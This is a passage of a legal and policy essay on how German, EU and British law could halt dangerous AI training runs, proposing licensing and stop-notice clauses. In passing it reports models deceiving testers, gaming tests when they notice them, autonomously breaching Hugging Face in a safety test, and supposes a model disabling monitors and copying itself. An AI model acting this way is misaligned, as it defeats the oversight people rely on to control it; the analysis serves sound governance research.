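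If a model is already on sale, however, the Commission considers later training by the same provider to be part of the same model's life. Suppose a developer releases a model in March and in June begins further training that makes it much better at hacking. The Commission could argue that stopping this training is a mitigation measure under Article 93. Nobody has tested the argument, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

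The EU's code of practice for these models goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign promise to proceed with a model's development only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they make the first assessment of those risks themselves.

#### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use a model for a long time before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He is particularly concerned about models that do AI research, because they could help train more capable successors faster than people can check them. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it said it had met the goal.

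Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act probably covers most internal use. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, including "for own use in the Union". Under the recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. An engineer who uses a model to write code needs software around it, so by this reasoning the model falls under the Act as soon as the company's staff start working with it.

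The developer could rely on two exemptions. One recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To decide what counts as "scientific", Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes laboratory work with less than a tonne of a substance a year from research to improve a product or scale up its production. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would be scientific, but using a powerful model to speed up work on the next commercial one would not.

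The comparison makes sense for purpose but is weaker for scale. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is also scientific research, and he considers the whole question open. There is also a geographical gap, because a company that uses a model only at its offices in California is not using it in the Union, though the Act might apply if staff in Europe work with the results.

#### Whether Germany could act alone

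If the Bundestag wanted to let a federal agency halt training runs in German data centres, Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the German text of the AI Act, would be a serious obstacle. According to the recital, the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to.

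Germany could reply that the EU cannot have settled the rules for an activity that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act, and that a recital cannot override an article. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), by the parliament's research service, observes that other law continues to apply alongside the Act, which is not a complete code. The Act also leaves national security to the member states. The reply is strong enough to justify trying a national law, but a company would challenge the law at once, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

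The old police power still applies. If a model in a Frankfurt data centre were breaking into hospital networks, the authorities of the *Land* could order the operator to disconnect it, because harm would be sufficiently likely. A training run that merely worries some experts is at most a suspected danger, so officials could investigate it but not shut it down.

### What British authorities could use

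In July 2024 the British government promised legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a bill to create an AI authority, but private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

The AI Security Institute, a part of the science ministry that tests advanced models, has no statutory powers. Developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot compel them to hand over a model. If it finds something alarming, it can warn the developer and advise ministers, but it cannot delay a release.

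#### Prohibition notices

The British power that comes closest to a precautionary stop on training is in section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which protects the public from the risks of an employer's business. An AI company in London is an employer, and training a model is part of its business.

Under section 22, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice. The notice can take effect immediately and can cover an activity that has not started. Disobeying it is a crime. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. Since the section refers to activities rather than products, its wording covers a training run in Britain.

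The difficulty is proving a risk. In the Science Museum case a possibility of danger was enough, but everyone knew that the bacteria could kill. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster who had been convicted after a three-year-old pupil jumped from playground steps and later died. It held that the risk must be real and not fanciful or hypothetical. An inspector with test results showing that a model gives a novice working instructions for a pathogen would have a fair case, although the company would answer that the injury depends on a criminal's decision. A general fear that future models may escape control would probably fail.

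A tribunal can also overturn a notice based on early evidence if later evidence undermines it. In 2013 an inspector prohibited the use of corroded stairways to the helicopter deck on a Chevron platform in the North Sea. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the tribunal could rely on these results even though the inspector had not had them. A developer could use new safety tests in the same way, which is fair to the developer and gives it a reason to do them.

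In practice, the Health and Safety Executive concentrates on familiar injuries and has little experience of advanced models. The AI Security Institute has that experience but no power to act on it. The institute is free to give its findings to an inspector, but it would risk losing the cooperation of the companies that let it test their models.

#### Product safety and national security

Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, authorities can suspend sales of dangerous consumer products or recall them, and must take due account of the precautionary principle. The regulations suit a talking toy that gives children dangerous advice, but probably do not cover a model that people reach only through a website. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new rules about product risks, but it defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers can therefore use it to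 regulate the AI in a boiler, but would need another statute to regulate a model on its own.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister block or unwind a deal that threatens national security. Buyers of certain AI companies must notify the government in advance, and the Act can also cover the purchase of algorithms and other know-how. If a foreign company wanted to buy a British AI laboratory, the minister could impose conditions on how the laboratory protects its models. The power applies only to transactions, so the minister could not use it against a company training a model with its own money.

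Ministers could do far more under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, including bans on activities, if an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare is happening or about to happen. The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven. Ministers did not use this power even in the Covid pandemic. They could use it to shut every data centre in the country, but only once a disaster is close. It is therefore a power against danger in the German sense, and of little use for precaution.

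| Power | Who holds it | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Not for a new model; arguably for further training of a model already on sale |
| AI Act powers over AI systems | National authorities and the AI Office | No |
| German police law | Authorities of the *Länder* | Yes, if serious harm is sufficiently likely |
| Prohibition notice | British health and safety inspectors | Yes, if they can show a real risk of serious injury |
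| British product safety law | Local authorities and ministers | No |
| National Security and Investment Act | The responsible minister | Only as a condition of a transaction |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Yes, for up to 30 days in an emergency |

The laws that could stop a training run are thus old and general, and all of them require more evidence of harm than a precautionary rule would. The one law written for advanced AI can be applied on weaker evidence, but it takes effect mainly when the model goes on sale.

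### The German duty to protect, applied to AI

An authority with these powers may decline to use them. Whether the German constitution obliges the state to act depends largely on the principles of the collider decision.

#### Whether the warnings are substantiated

The collider complainant had no coherent, published account of the disaster she feared, and she did not answer her critics. Warnings about AI are much stronger on all these points. Researchers have published detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and others have criticised them at length.

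Expert opinion is also less one-sided than it was about the collider. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. The report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. Models have advanced quickly since, so a court would need newer evidence.

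*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the researchers asked thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is useful for the collider test because the court asked whether experts discuss the harm as a comprehensible possibility or cannot fully exclude it. It doesn't establish a probability, since someone can think a disaster is possible but very unlikely.

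A careful complainant would separate two warnings. The first is that a model could help someone create a biological weapon. Nobody disputes that pathogens can kill on a large scale, but it is unclear how much a model adds to what a novice could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* found that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is close to the nuclear cases, where everyone accepted the hazard but disputed the controls.

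The other warning is that a model might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. This resembles the collider case more, because experts disagree about whether the hazard exists. The complainant could point to experiments in which models deceive their testers or exploit loopholes. These support some steps in the argument, much as the studies in *Pfizer* supported the steps by which resistance could spread. She would have to avoid claiming that a superintelligent model would hide every sign of danger. Good and bad behaviour would both count as evidence for that claim, so nobody could check it independently, and the court has already refused to accept such warnings.

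The warning about weapons would probably pass the court's test of substance today. The warning about loss of control might also pass if it were tied to measurable capabilities, because the court asked for greater care in unexplored areas of science.

#### Whether the state takes part

If the state helps to create an apocalyptic risk, it may have to stop helping as well as supervise others. Germany supports AI through research grants, public computers and the software its ministries buy. Most of this has little to do with the most dangerous models. For example, public money paid for the language model Teuken-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. This implies roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a sixtieth of the AI Act's threshold.

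This could change quickly. The JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich, jointly financed by the EU, the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia, has about 24,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the machine would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days. If its operators gave a developer that much time to train a model with dangerous capabilities, the state would be taking part about as directly as it did at CERN. Buying a few thousand chatbot licences for civil servants seems too remote, because the developer would train the model anyway.

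#### Whether existing protection is wholly inadequate

A complainant could argue that the existing measures are wholly inadequate for training and early internal use. The AI Act does not cover most of that period, no authority has to approve a training run, and police law applies only once there is a danger. Rules about release do not protect her from harm that could occur before it. She could also argue that the court required practical certainty that apocalyptic harm will not happen, and that no developer has offered that certainty.

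The government would answer that the state may choose its means. Developers must notify the Commission, test their models, guard them against theft and report serious incidents, and the Commission can take a model off the market. The government could also say that requiring developers to manage risks from development protects people during training, even if no official has the power to stop the training. On loss of control, it would cite the court's refusal to treat a theory as a real doubt just because nobody can disprove it.

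The government would probably win on released models, where the measures are imperfect but plainly more than nothing. Its case is weaker on models that a company trains and uses only internally. The court might still uphold the present law there, but it could require the government to investigate, since officials who rely on uncertain forecasts must gather the broadest possible information. The state would remain free to decide whether to restrict such models.

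Procedure is also an obstacle, because the Constitutional Court does not normally review EU law as long as the EU's courts protect fundamental rights to an equivalent standard. The complainant would therefore have to challenge something Germany itself has failed to do, such as use its vote in the Council to close the gap. She would be in much the same position as the woman who wanted Germany to use its vote at CERN.

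#### Developers in other countries

Most of the companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese. In *Ramstein*, the court made the state's duty to protect depend on a specific German contribution of some weight, but the complainants in that case lived in Yemen. People in Germany who fear a foreign model are asking the state to protect its own population from a harm from abroad, and where the model was trained doesn't obviously affect that claim.

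Where a model runs affects what Germany can do about it. A German court cannot order a data centre in Texas to stop, and Germany has no inspectors there. At most, a court could realistically require Germany to restrict the model at home and press for international rules, as the 2021 climate decision required it to do about emissions. Schmidt and Vöneky note in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021) that lawyers still dispute whether states must regulate companies outside their territory, though Vöneky has argued elsewhere that states must.

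### British duties

British ministers have no comparable constitutional duty. The Environment Act requires them to consider precaution, but only in relation to the natural environment, so the duty barely applies to AI. When ministers make policy on data centres, they must consider the water and energy the buildings use. The Act does not require them to consider whether a model trained there might help a terrorist, unless the attack would also damage the natural environment, for instance by spreading a disease among wild birds.

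Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, comes closer. The European Court of Human Rights has derived two kinds of protective duty from it. The narrower one, from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), requires the authorities to take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes. A diffuse threat from AI would seldom meet that test.

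The broader duty requires a state to regulate dangerous activities. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the court held that a state must have rules, suited to the particular hazard, for licensing, operating and supervising such activities. A court would not have to go much further to apply this to a laboratory whose own tests show that its model can help make a biological weapon.

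In January 2025 the court added an element of precaution in *Cannavacciuolo v Italy*, which concerned a region near Naples where criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades. The court held that scientific uncertainty about the pollution's precise effects on a particular resident did not release Italy from its duty to protect that person. But the pollution was well documented, and only its effect on each person was uncertain. A claimant seeking protection from an AI system that has harmed nobody would have to persuade the court to go further.

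British courts apply these duties through the Human Rights Act, but they are reluctant to decide which measures a public authority must take. In 2021 a High Court judge declared what the Environment Agency had to do to protect a five-year-old boy from gases from a Staffordshire landfill. The Court of Appeal set the declaration aside a few months later and left the decision to the agency. A successful claim about AI might establish that ministers had neglected a known threat to life, but it could not force Parliament to pass an AI Act.

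### Scholars who want a stronger duty

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They say that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that the right to life requires states to take positive steps against threats. Together, they reason, these rules bar a state from putting off regulation merely because scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

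Article 25 of Germany's Basic Law makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above ordinary statutes. If precaution were such a rule, a German court could apply it without waiting for parliament. In Britain, an Act of Parliament would still prevail over it.

Its weakest point is the claim about the principle's status. Governments and tribunals have never agreed that precaution binds every state in every field. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on European restrictions on genetically modified crops, declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still disputed. Even if they are right about its status, the duty to take regulatory action may be modest, because a state could meet it by requiring developers to test their models and report the results.

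They also argue that existing laws do not address the existential threat. That is true of the AI Act's wording, which never mentions extinction. However, Pistillo notes that the EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider one of the main ways people fear losing control of AI. The better criticism of the Act is that it gives nobody a clear power to stop such work.

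*In Dubio Pro Futura* (Bublitz and Winter, 2022) proposes a new legal decision rule to protect humanity's long-term interests and avert catastrophes, including those from unaligned AI (systems whose aims conflict with those of people). The name adapts *in dubio pro reo*, the maxim that a criminal court must resolve doubt in favour of the accused. Future people, like the accused, could lose everything through a wrong decision, but they have no lawyer to represent them.

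A rule of this kind could help a judge or an official who finds the arguments evenly balanced. It works less well when both choices affect the future. A pause in AI development might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure for a disease, which would then kill people for another generation. The judge or official would have to decide which choice serves the future before resolving any doubt in its favour. A criminal court does not have this problem, because an acquittal always favours the accused.

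Schmidt and Vöneky, both then at the University of Freiburg, think that prior approval and liability after the event, even combined, do not protect people well enough against high-risk AI products. They would also require a company to pay into a fund after developing such a product but before selling it. Independent experts would assess the risk and help to set the amount, and authorities would collect data on how the product performs in use. They model the scheme on banking regulation, which makes banks hold capital against losses.

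If experts put the chance of an accident costing €10 billion at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is €10 million, and a deposit of about that size would give the company a reason to make the product safer. The company would not need to find an insurer for a risk that nobody has insured before. Schmidt and Vöneky discuss several possible objections, including that companies may lack the money, independent experts may be hard to find, and the state might regulate too early.

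The timing matters more for catastrophic risk. The company would pay after development, so the deposit would not restrain a dangerous training run unless the developer expected to sell the result. The method also requires putting a price on the harm. Schmidt and Vöneky think states should not ignore the possibility that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity, which they describe as improbable but catastrophic. No deposit could compensate for that, and a company that believed it impossible would regard the payment as a tax.

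## How a legal trigger for AI training or deployment could be written

To stop a dangerous training run, officials need a legal trigger based on something they can observe before the run ends. A deposit that a company pays after development comes too late. The four main candidates for this trigger are the amount of training compute, the model's tested capabilities, an incident, and the developer's failure to show that its safeguards are adequate.

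### What the trigger could measure

#### Training compute

A law can require notice or a licence before a training run begins, because a developer has to plan its compute in advance. If it rents 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it will reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Officials can check that estimate against the number of chips and the electricity bill.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers chose this measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large collection of text. For years, larger pretraining runs produced better models fairly predictably. They also needed scarce chips that few companies could afford, so regulators could concentrate on a handful of large firms. The EU set its presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump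 revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶.

The link between training scale and capability has since weakened. Developers also improve results by letting a model reason at length before it answers, which takes compute every time someone uses the model but does not add to the training total. Caputo thought in January 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits because the supply of good text was running out. Even if he was wrong, a threshold based on training compute misses capability gained in other ways.

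A fixed compute threshold also becomes less suited to its purpose over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer can build a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ no longer covers it. As chips get cheaper, companies with harmless products also start to cross the threshold.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easy to enforce and make developers' obligations clear, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A broad principle, such as a duty to make systems safe, adapts better but is harder to enforce. For the most advanced AI, the paper recommends starting mainly with principles under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn more.

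Compute therefore works well for deciding which developers must report to an authority, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

#### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something specified, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Unlike a compute threshold, it covers small models that have the dangerous capability and exempts large ones that lack it. It is also much closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

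A trigger based on capability tests has a weakness, because a test can show that a capability is present but seldom that it is absent. Testers may ask the wrong questions or run out of time. Some testers say developers now give them far less time before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI said it wants to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", in a post quoted by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). More capable models can also notice that they are being tested and adjust their answers.

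Nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can forecast its average performance from smaller models, but Caputo notes that unexpected abilities sometimes appear. A capability trigger can still take effect before training ends if the developer must pause at fixed points and let testers examine the unfinished model. Engineers already save such intermediate versions, called checkpoints.

#### An incident

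An incident is the most convincing evidence of the four, because an authority can use it to show that the hazard exists without relying on theory. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that they did so autonomously.

This kind of trigger can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first. The British traffic light rule for fracking rested on the same assumption. The trigger also depends on someone noticing and reporting those failures, and the developer usually knows about them first.

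The Hugging Face breach happened before release, so a law triggered only by incidents among customers would not have covered it. An incident in testing comes too late to stop the training that produced the model, but it can justify stopping further training, internal use or the next training run.

#### Failure to show adequate safeguards

Under the fourth trigger, the developer has to show before training starts that it can keep the model secure, detect misbehaviour and shut the model down. If it cannot show this, the restriction applies without officials having to predict a disaster. This trigger also covers hazards that nobody has tested for.

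It is hard to decide what is adequate. The law could end up rewarding well-written documents, or it could require proof that nobody can supply. Leaving the decision to developers would not solve the problem either. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that developers set their own acceptable level of risk and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it.

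A workable law would combine the four triggers. The amount of compute would determine who has to report to the authority, and the adequacy of safeguards would determine whether the training run may start. Capability tests and incidents would give officials grounds to stop it later. The law should also let the authority review a run below the compute threshold if there is specific evidence that it is dangerous.

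### Evidence from models that are harder to monitor

Every trigger except compute depends on people being able to see what a model does. Usually, another AI system monitors the model by reading its actions and the written reasoning that leads up to them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the British institute in December 2026, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

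The institute based this on its own tests of advanced models before release, which are better evidence than a forecast. The tests provide evidence about oversight rather than about how often models do harm. But if oversight is failing, a developer can no longer cite it to show that its models are not doing harm.

The legal effect of weaker monitoring depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the authority must show that a model is dangerous, weaker monitoring helps the developer, because less incriminating evidence is found. If the developer must show that its safeguards work, weaker monitoring counts against it. A legislature that expects monitoring to get worse therefore has a good reason to put the burden on the developer. It also has a reason to require developers to preserve whatever makes their models easier to monitor.

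The same finding could make the burden impossible to meet. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, in a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, a strict licensing rule would in effect ban such systems for now. Legislators should decide openly whether they want that result.

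### One training run under two clauses

Suppose a company plans the training run described above, with 100,000 chips and 10²⁶ FLOP, and wants to use the finished model internally for several months before selling it. The two clauses below are hypothetical and apply the German and British traditions to this run.

#### A German-style clause

1. Nobody may begin a training run expected to use 10²⁶ FLOP or more without a licence. The licence also covers use of the model inside the company.
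2. The authority may grant a licence only if the applicant has taken the precautions against mass loss of life, including loss of control over the model, that are necessary according to the state of science and technology.
3. The authority grants the licence in stages. Before each new stage, independent testers examine the model as it then stands.
4. The authority decides on each stage within a fixed period. If it refuses, it must name the missing precaution or the open scientific question, and the evidence that would settle it.
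5. The authority may suspend a licence if new findings show that the precautions are no longer sufficient.
6. The clause lapses after three years unless parliament renews it. An independent commission reports to parliament beforehand, using research paid for by a levy on applicants.

The standard in the second paragraph is taken from the Atomic Energy Act, so the authority must refuse if research shows that a model of this kind needs a form of monitoring that nobody has invented.

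The company would apply with its security plan, its monitoring methods and test results from earlier models. It could argue that the new model will be no more capable than models already in use, whose record the authority can examine. If the authority licenses the first tenth of the run, that stage takes about three days of computing, and the testers then examine the checkpoint.

Suppose testers find that the model behaves well in most tests but twice disabled a monitor in a simulated laboratory. They cannot tell whether this was a fault in the simulation or a sign of more dangerous behaviour to come. Precaution, as understood in the Wyhl judgment, covers such an unresolved suspicion, so the authority would withhold permission for the second stage until the company explained the behaviour or added a safeguard that did not depend on the monitor.

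Courts would largely defer to that assessment, but the restriction would still have to be proportionate. The staged licence is easier to justify than an outright ban because it gives the company a way to continue. The fixed deadlines protect the company from indefinite delay by the authority.

The clause has two serious weaknesses. The AI Act may prevent Germany from adopting it alone, so the EU might have to adopt it instead. The authority may also keep asking for more evidence, because it will be blamed for a disaster but not for a discovery that never happened. The duty to name the missing evidence limits this but does not remove the incentive.

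#### A British-style clause

1. A developer must reduce the risk of death or serious injury to the public from training, testing and internal use of a model so far as is reasonably practicable.
2. At least 60 days before a run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the developer must give the regulator a written case explaining the risks, the safeguards, and why further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate.
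3. The regulator may issue a stop notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that training or using the model could cause mass loss of life. It needs a credible account of how the harm would come about, supported by a test result, an incident or a comparison with a model known to be dangerous.
4. A notice takes effect at once and lasts 28 days. The regulator may renew it, up to six months in total, if it publishes its reasons. A longer halt needs a vote in Parliament.
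5. The notice must state which tests or safeguards would lift it. The regulator must withdraw it when the developer meets them.
6. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the regulator may maintain the notice within these limits even though no further safeguard is practicable.

Under this clause, the company does not need permission to begin the training run. It submits its case and can start if the regulator does nothing for 60 days. The duty in the first paragraph applies throughout, so the company must act on what it learns during training even if no inspector is monitoring the run.

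The regulator could issue a stop notice over the two disabled monitors only if it could explain how such behaviour might lead to mass death. It might reason that the company plans to let the model write security software, and that a model able to switch off monitors there could copy itself or help an attacker. If the tribunal hearing the company's appeal found this too speculative, the run would continue, whereas the German clause would keep it on hold on the same facts.

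Stopping a training run costs much less than stopping a chemical plant, because engineers can save the model and resume later. The main expense is idle chips. At £2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost £4.8 million a day, or about £134 million over 28 days. If the suspicion is well founded, that is small compared with the damage the notice is meant to prevent.

The sixth paragraph fills a gap in the 1974 Act. An employer complies with that Act if it has done everything reasonably practicable, even if a high risk remains. For a technology whose safeguards are immature, this duty alone would allow the most dangerous training run to go ahead if nobody knew how to make it safer.

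| | German-style clause | British-style clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the run starts | A licensing authority | The developer, unless the regulator stops it |
| What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | The company has to wait | The run continues unless there is a credible account of mass harm |
| How long a restriction lasts | Until the company qualifies for a licence, or the clause lapses | 28 days, renewable to six months, then only by vote of Parliament |
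| What lifts it | Evidence that the necessary precautions are in place | Passing the tests or adding the safeguards named in the notice |
| Main danger | An authority that never finds the evidence sufficient | A regulator that notices too late |

The British clause needs a regulator that can read a technical safety case in 60 days and respond to new results within hours. Giving the AI Security Institute these powers would supply much of the expertise but end the voluntary relationship through which it now gets access. Schuett and colleagues call for urgently building regulatory capacity, since broad standards achieve little if the only people who understand the safeguards work for the developer.

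For a run like this one, the British clause is better suited to a hazard that gives warnings, but a legislature can count on warnings less as monitoring gets worse. The German clause is the better fit if the hazard could become irreversible before anyone notices.

### What legislators and campaigners have proposed

#### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

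This is a proof-of-safety rule that also requires public support before it can end. The public-support requirement has a basis in German constitutional law, since the nuclear judgment allowed parliament to consider whether society accepts a high-risk technology. A parliamentary vote would be one way to establish that support.

The statement is incomplete as a legal trigger, which is understandable in a text of a few lines. It does not specify which authority decides when scientists agree, what share of them must agree, or who would do the research. The British fracking moratorium shows how long such a condition can remain unmet. More basically, superintelligence is a result, and officials have to decide about a training run before anyone knows its result.

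In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a British signatory of an open letter for an international ban proposes a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. Banning "pursuit" makes the trigger the developer's aim, so the law could apply before superintelligence exists. It would easily cover a company that has announced this goal, but a rival could train the same model and call it a programming assistant. The bill would therefore still need a measurable threshold, such as compute combined with tests of whether a model can do AI research unaided.

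The article also quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". Supporters of a ban can agree, but this condition covers only deployment. A company could meet it and still train such a system and keep it in the laboratory, so the condition would not prevent any danger that begins there.

#### California and New York

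California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold as the two clauses. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines this risk by reference to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, a stage the AI Act may not cover.

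No official can use the Act to stop a training run or a release. A developer that breaks its published promises risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a large model. The Act is best seen as a way to collect the evidence that a later trigger would need.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

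The abandoned sentence was the closest either state came to a precautionary trigger, but it too concerned deployment. It also would have left the developer to judge what was unreasonable until the attorney general went to court.

#### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The most drastic restriction on AI so far came from export controls, which were written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to order Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply.

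According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It examined a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the evidence as weak, and the government had reason not to publish a working method of attack.

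On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed Anthropic's commitments in the letter ending the restriction. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

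NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what level of risk led to the order or what evidence ended it, and other developers cannot learn from the case how to avoid a similar order.

The episode shows that a government can force a model off the market within hours if it runs on computers the developer controls. It also shows the problem with a trigger that has no published test. Anthropic argued that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

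If a British minister acted like this, the company could ask, as in *Bank Mellat*, why it had been singled out if rival models had the same abilities, and why it had no chance to respond first. Secrecy is only a partial answer, because a minister who cannot publish the details of an attack can still give them to the developer, and to a judge in private. Under the British-style clause above, the notice would also have to name the tests for lifting it.

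### The objections and their replies

#### Lost benefits

Critics of precaution mainly object to giving up real gains to avoid uncertain harm. Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the "concrete benefits" of AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precaution could "stifle further innovation" and recommends case-based rules for specific applications instead of general ones.

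Restrictions do deprive people of benefits, as Sunstein's example of heart patients shows, but the size of the loss depends on the restriction. A 28-day halt delays the benefits of one model by 28 days, and people can keep using existing models in the meantime. A ban without an end date is much harder to defend on these grounds.

Waiting can also do harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which each infected person infects several others. If cases double every three days, a government that waits 15 days for better data faces 32 times as many. When harm multiplies like this, delay can do far more damage than early action, so a cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution. The argument applies to a model that spreads copies of itself or speeds up its own development, but not to slow-growing, reversible harms, for which AEI's case-based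 rules are probably better.

Other writers dispute that precaution suppresses innovation. Stirling (2016), a professor of science policy, says critics often pay little attention to the form precaution takes in a particular setting. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research body, argues that precaution need not lead to a ban and can steer innovation towards socially useful ends. A licensing rule could have that effect if developers needed better monitoring tools to qualify for a licence, because those tools would then be valuable to them.

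#### Moving development abroad

According to NDTV Profit, critics argued that the June order had "handed valuable time to Chinese open-source developers". The same worry applies to a training licence. If Germany refuses to license a training run, the company can rent chips in another country, and Germany loses the jobs, the tax revenue and any chance to inspect the model.

The usual reply to the objection that developers can train abroad is that a state can make access to its market depend on how a company trained its model, wherever it did so. This works for a company that wants German customers and runs the model on its own computers. It works badly for models that anyone can download, and not at all for a developer that only uses its model internally in another country. Few of the largest training runs take place in Germany or Britain, so training abroad limits what a national trigger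 can achieve there more than any other problem raised against it.

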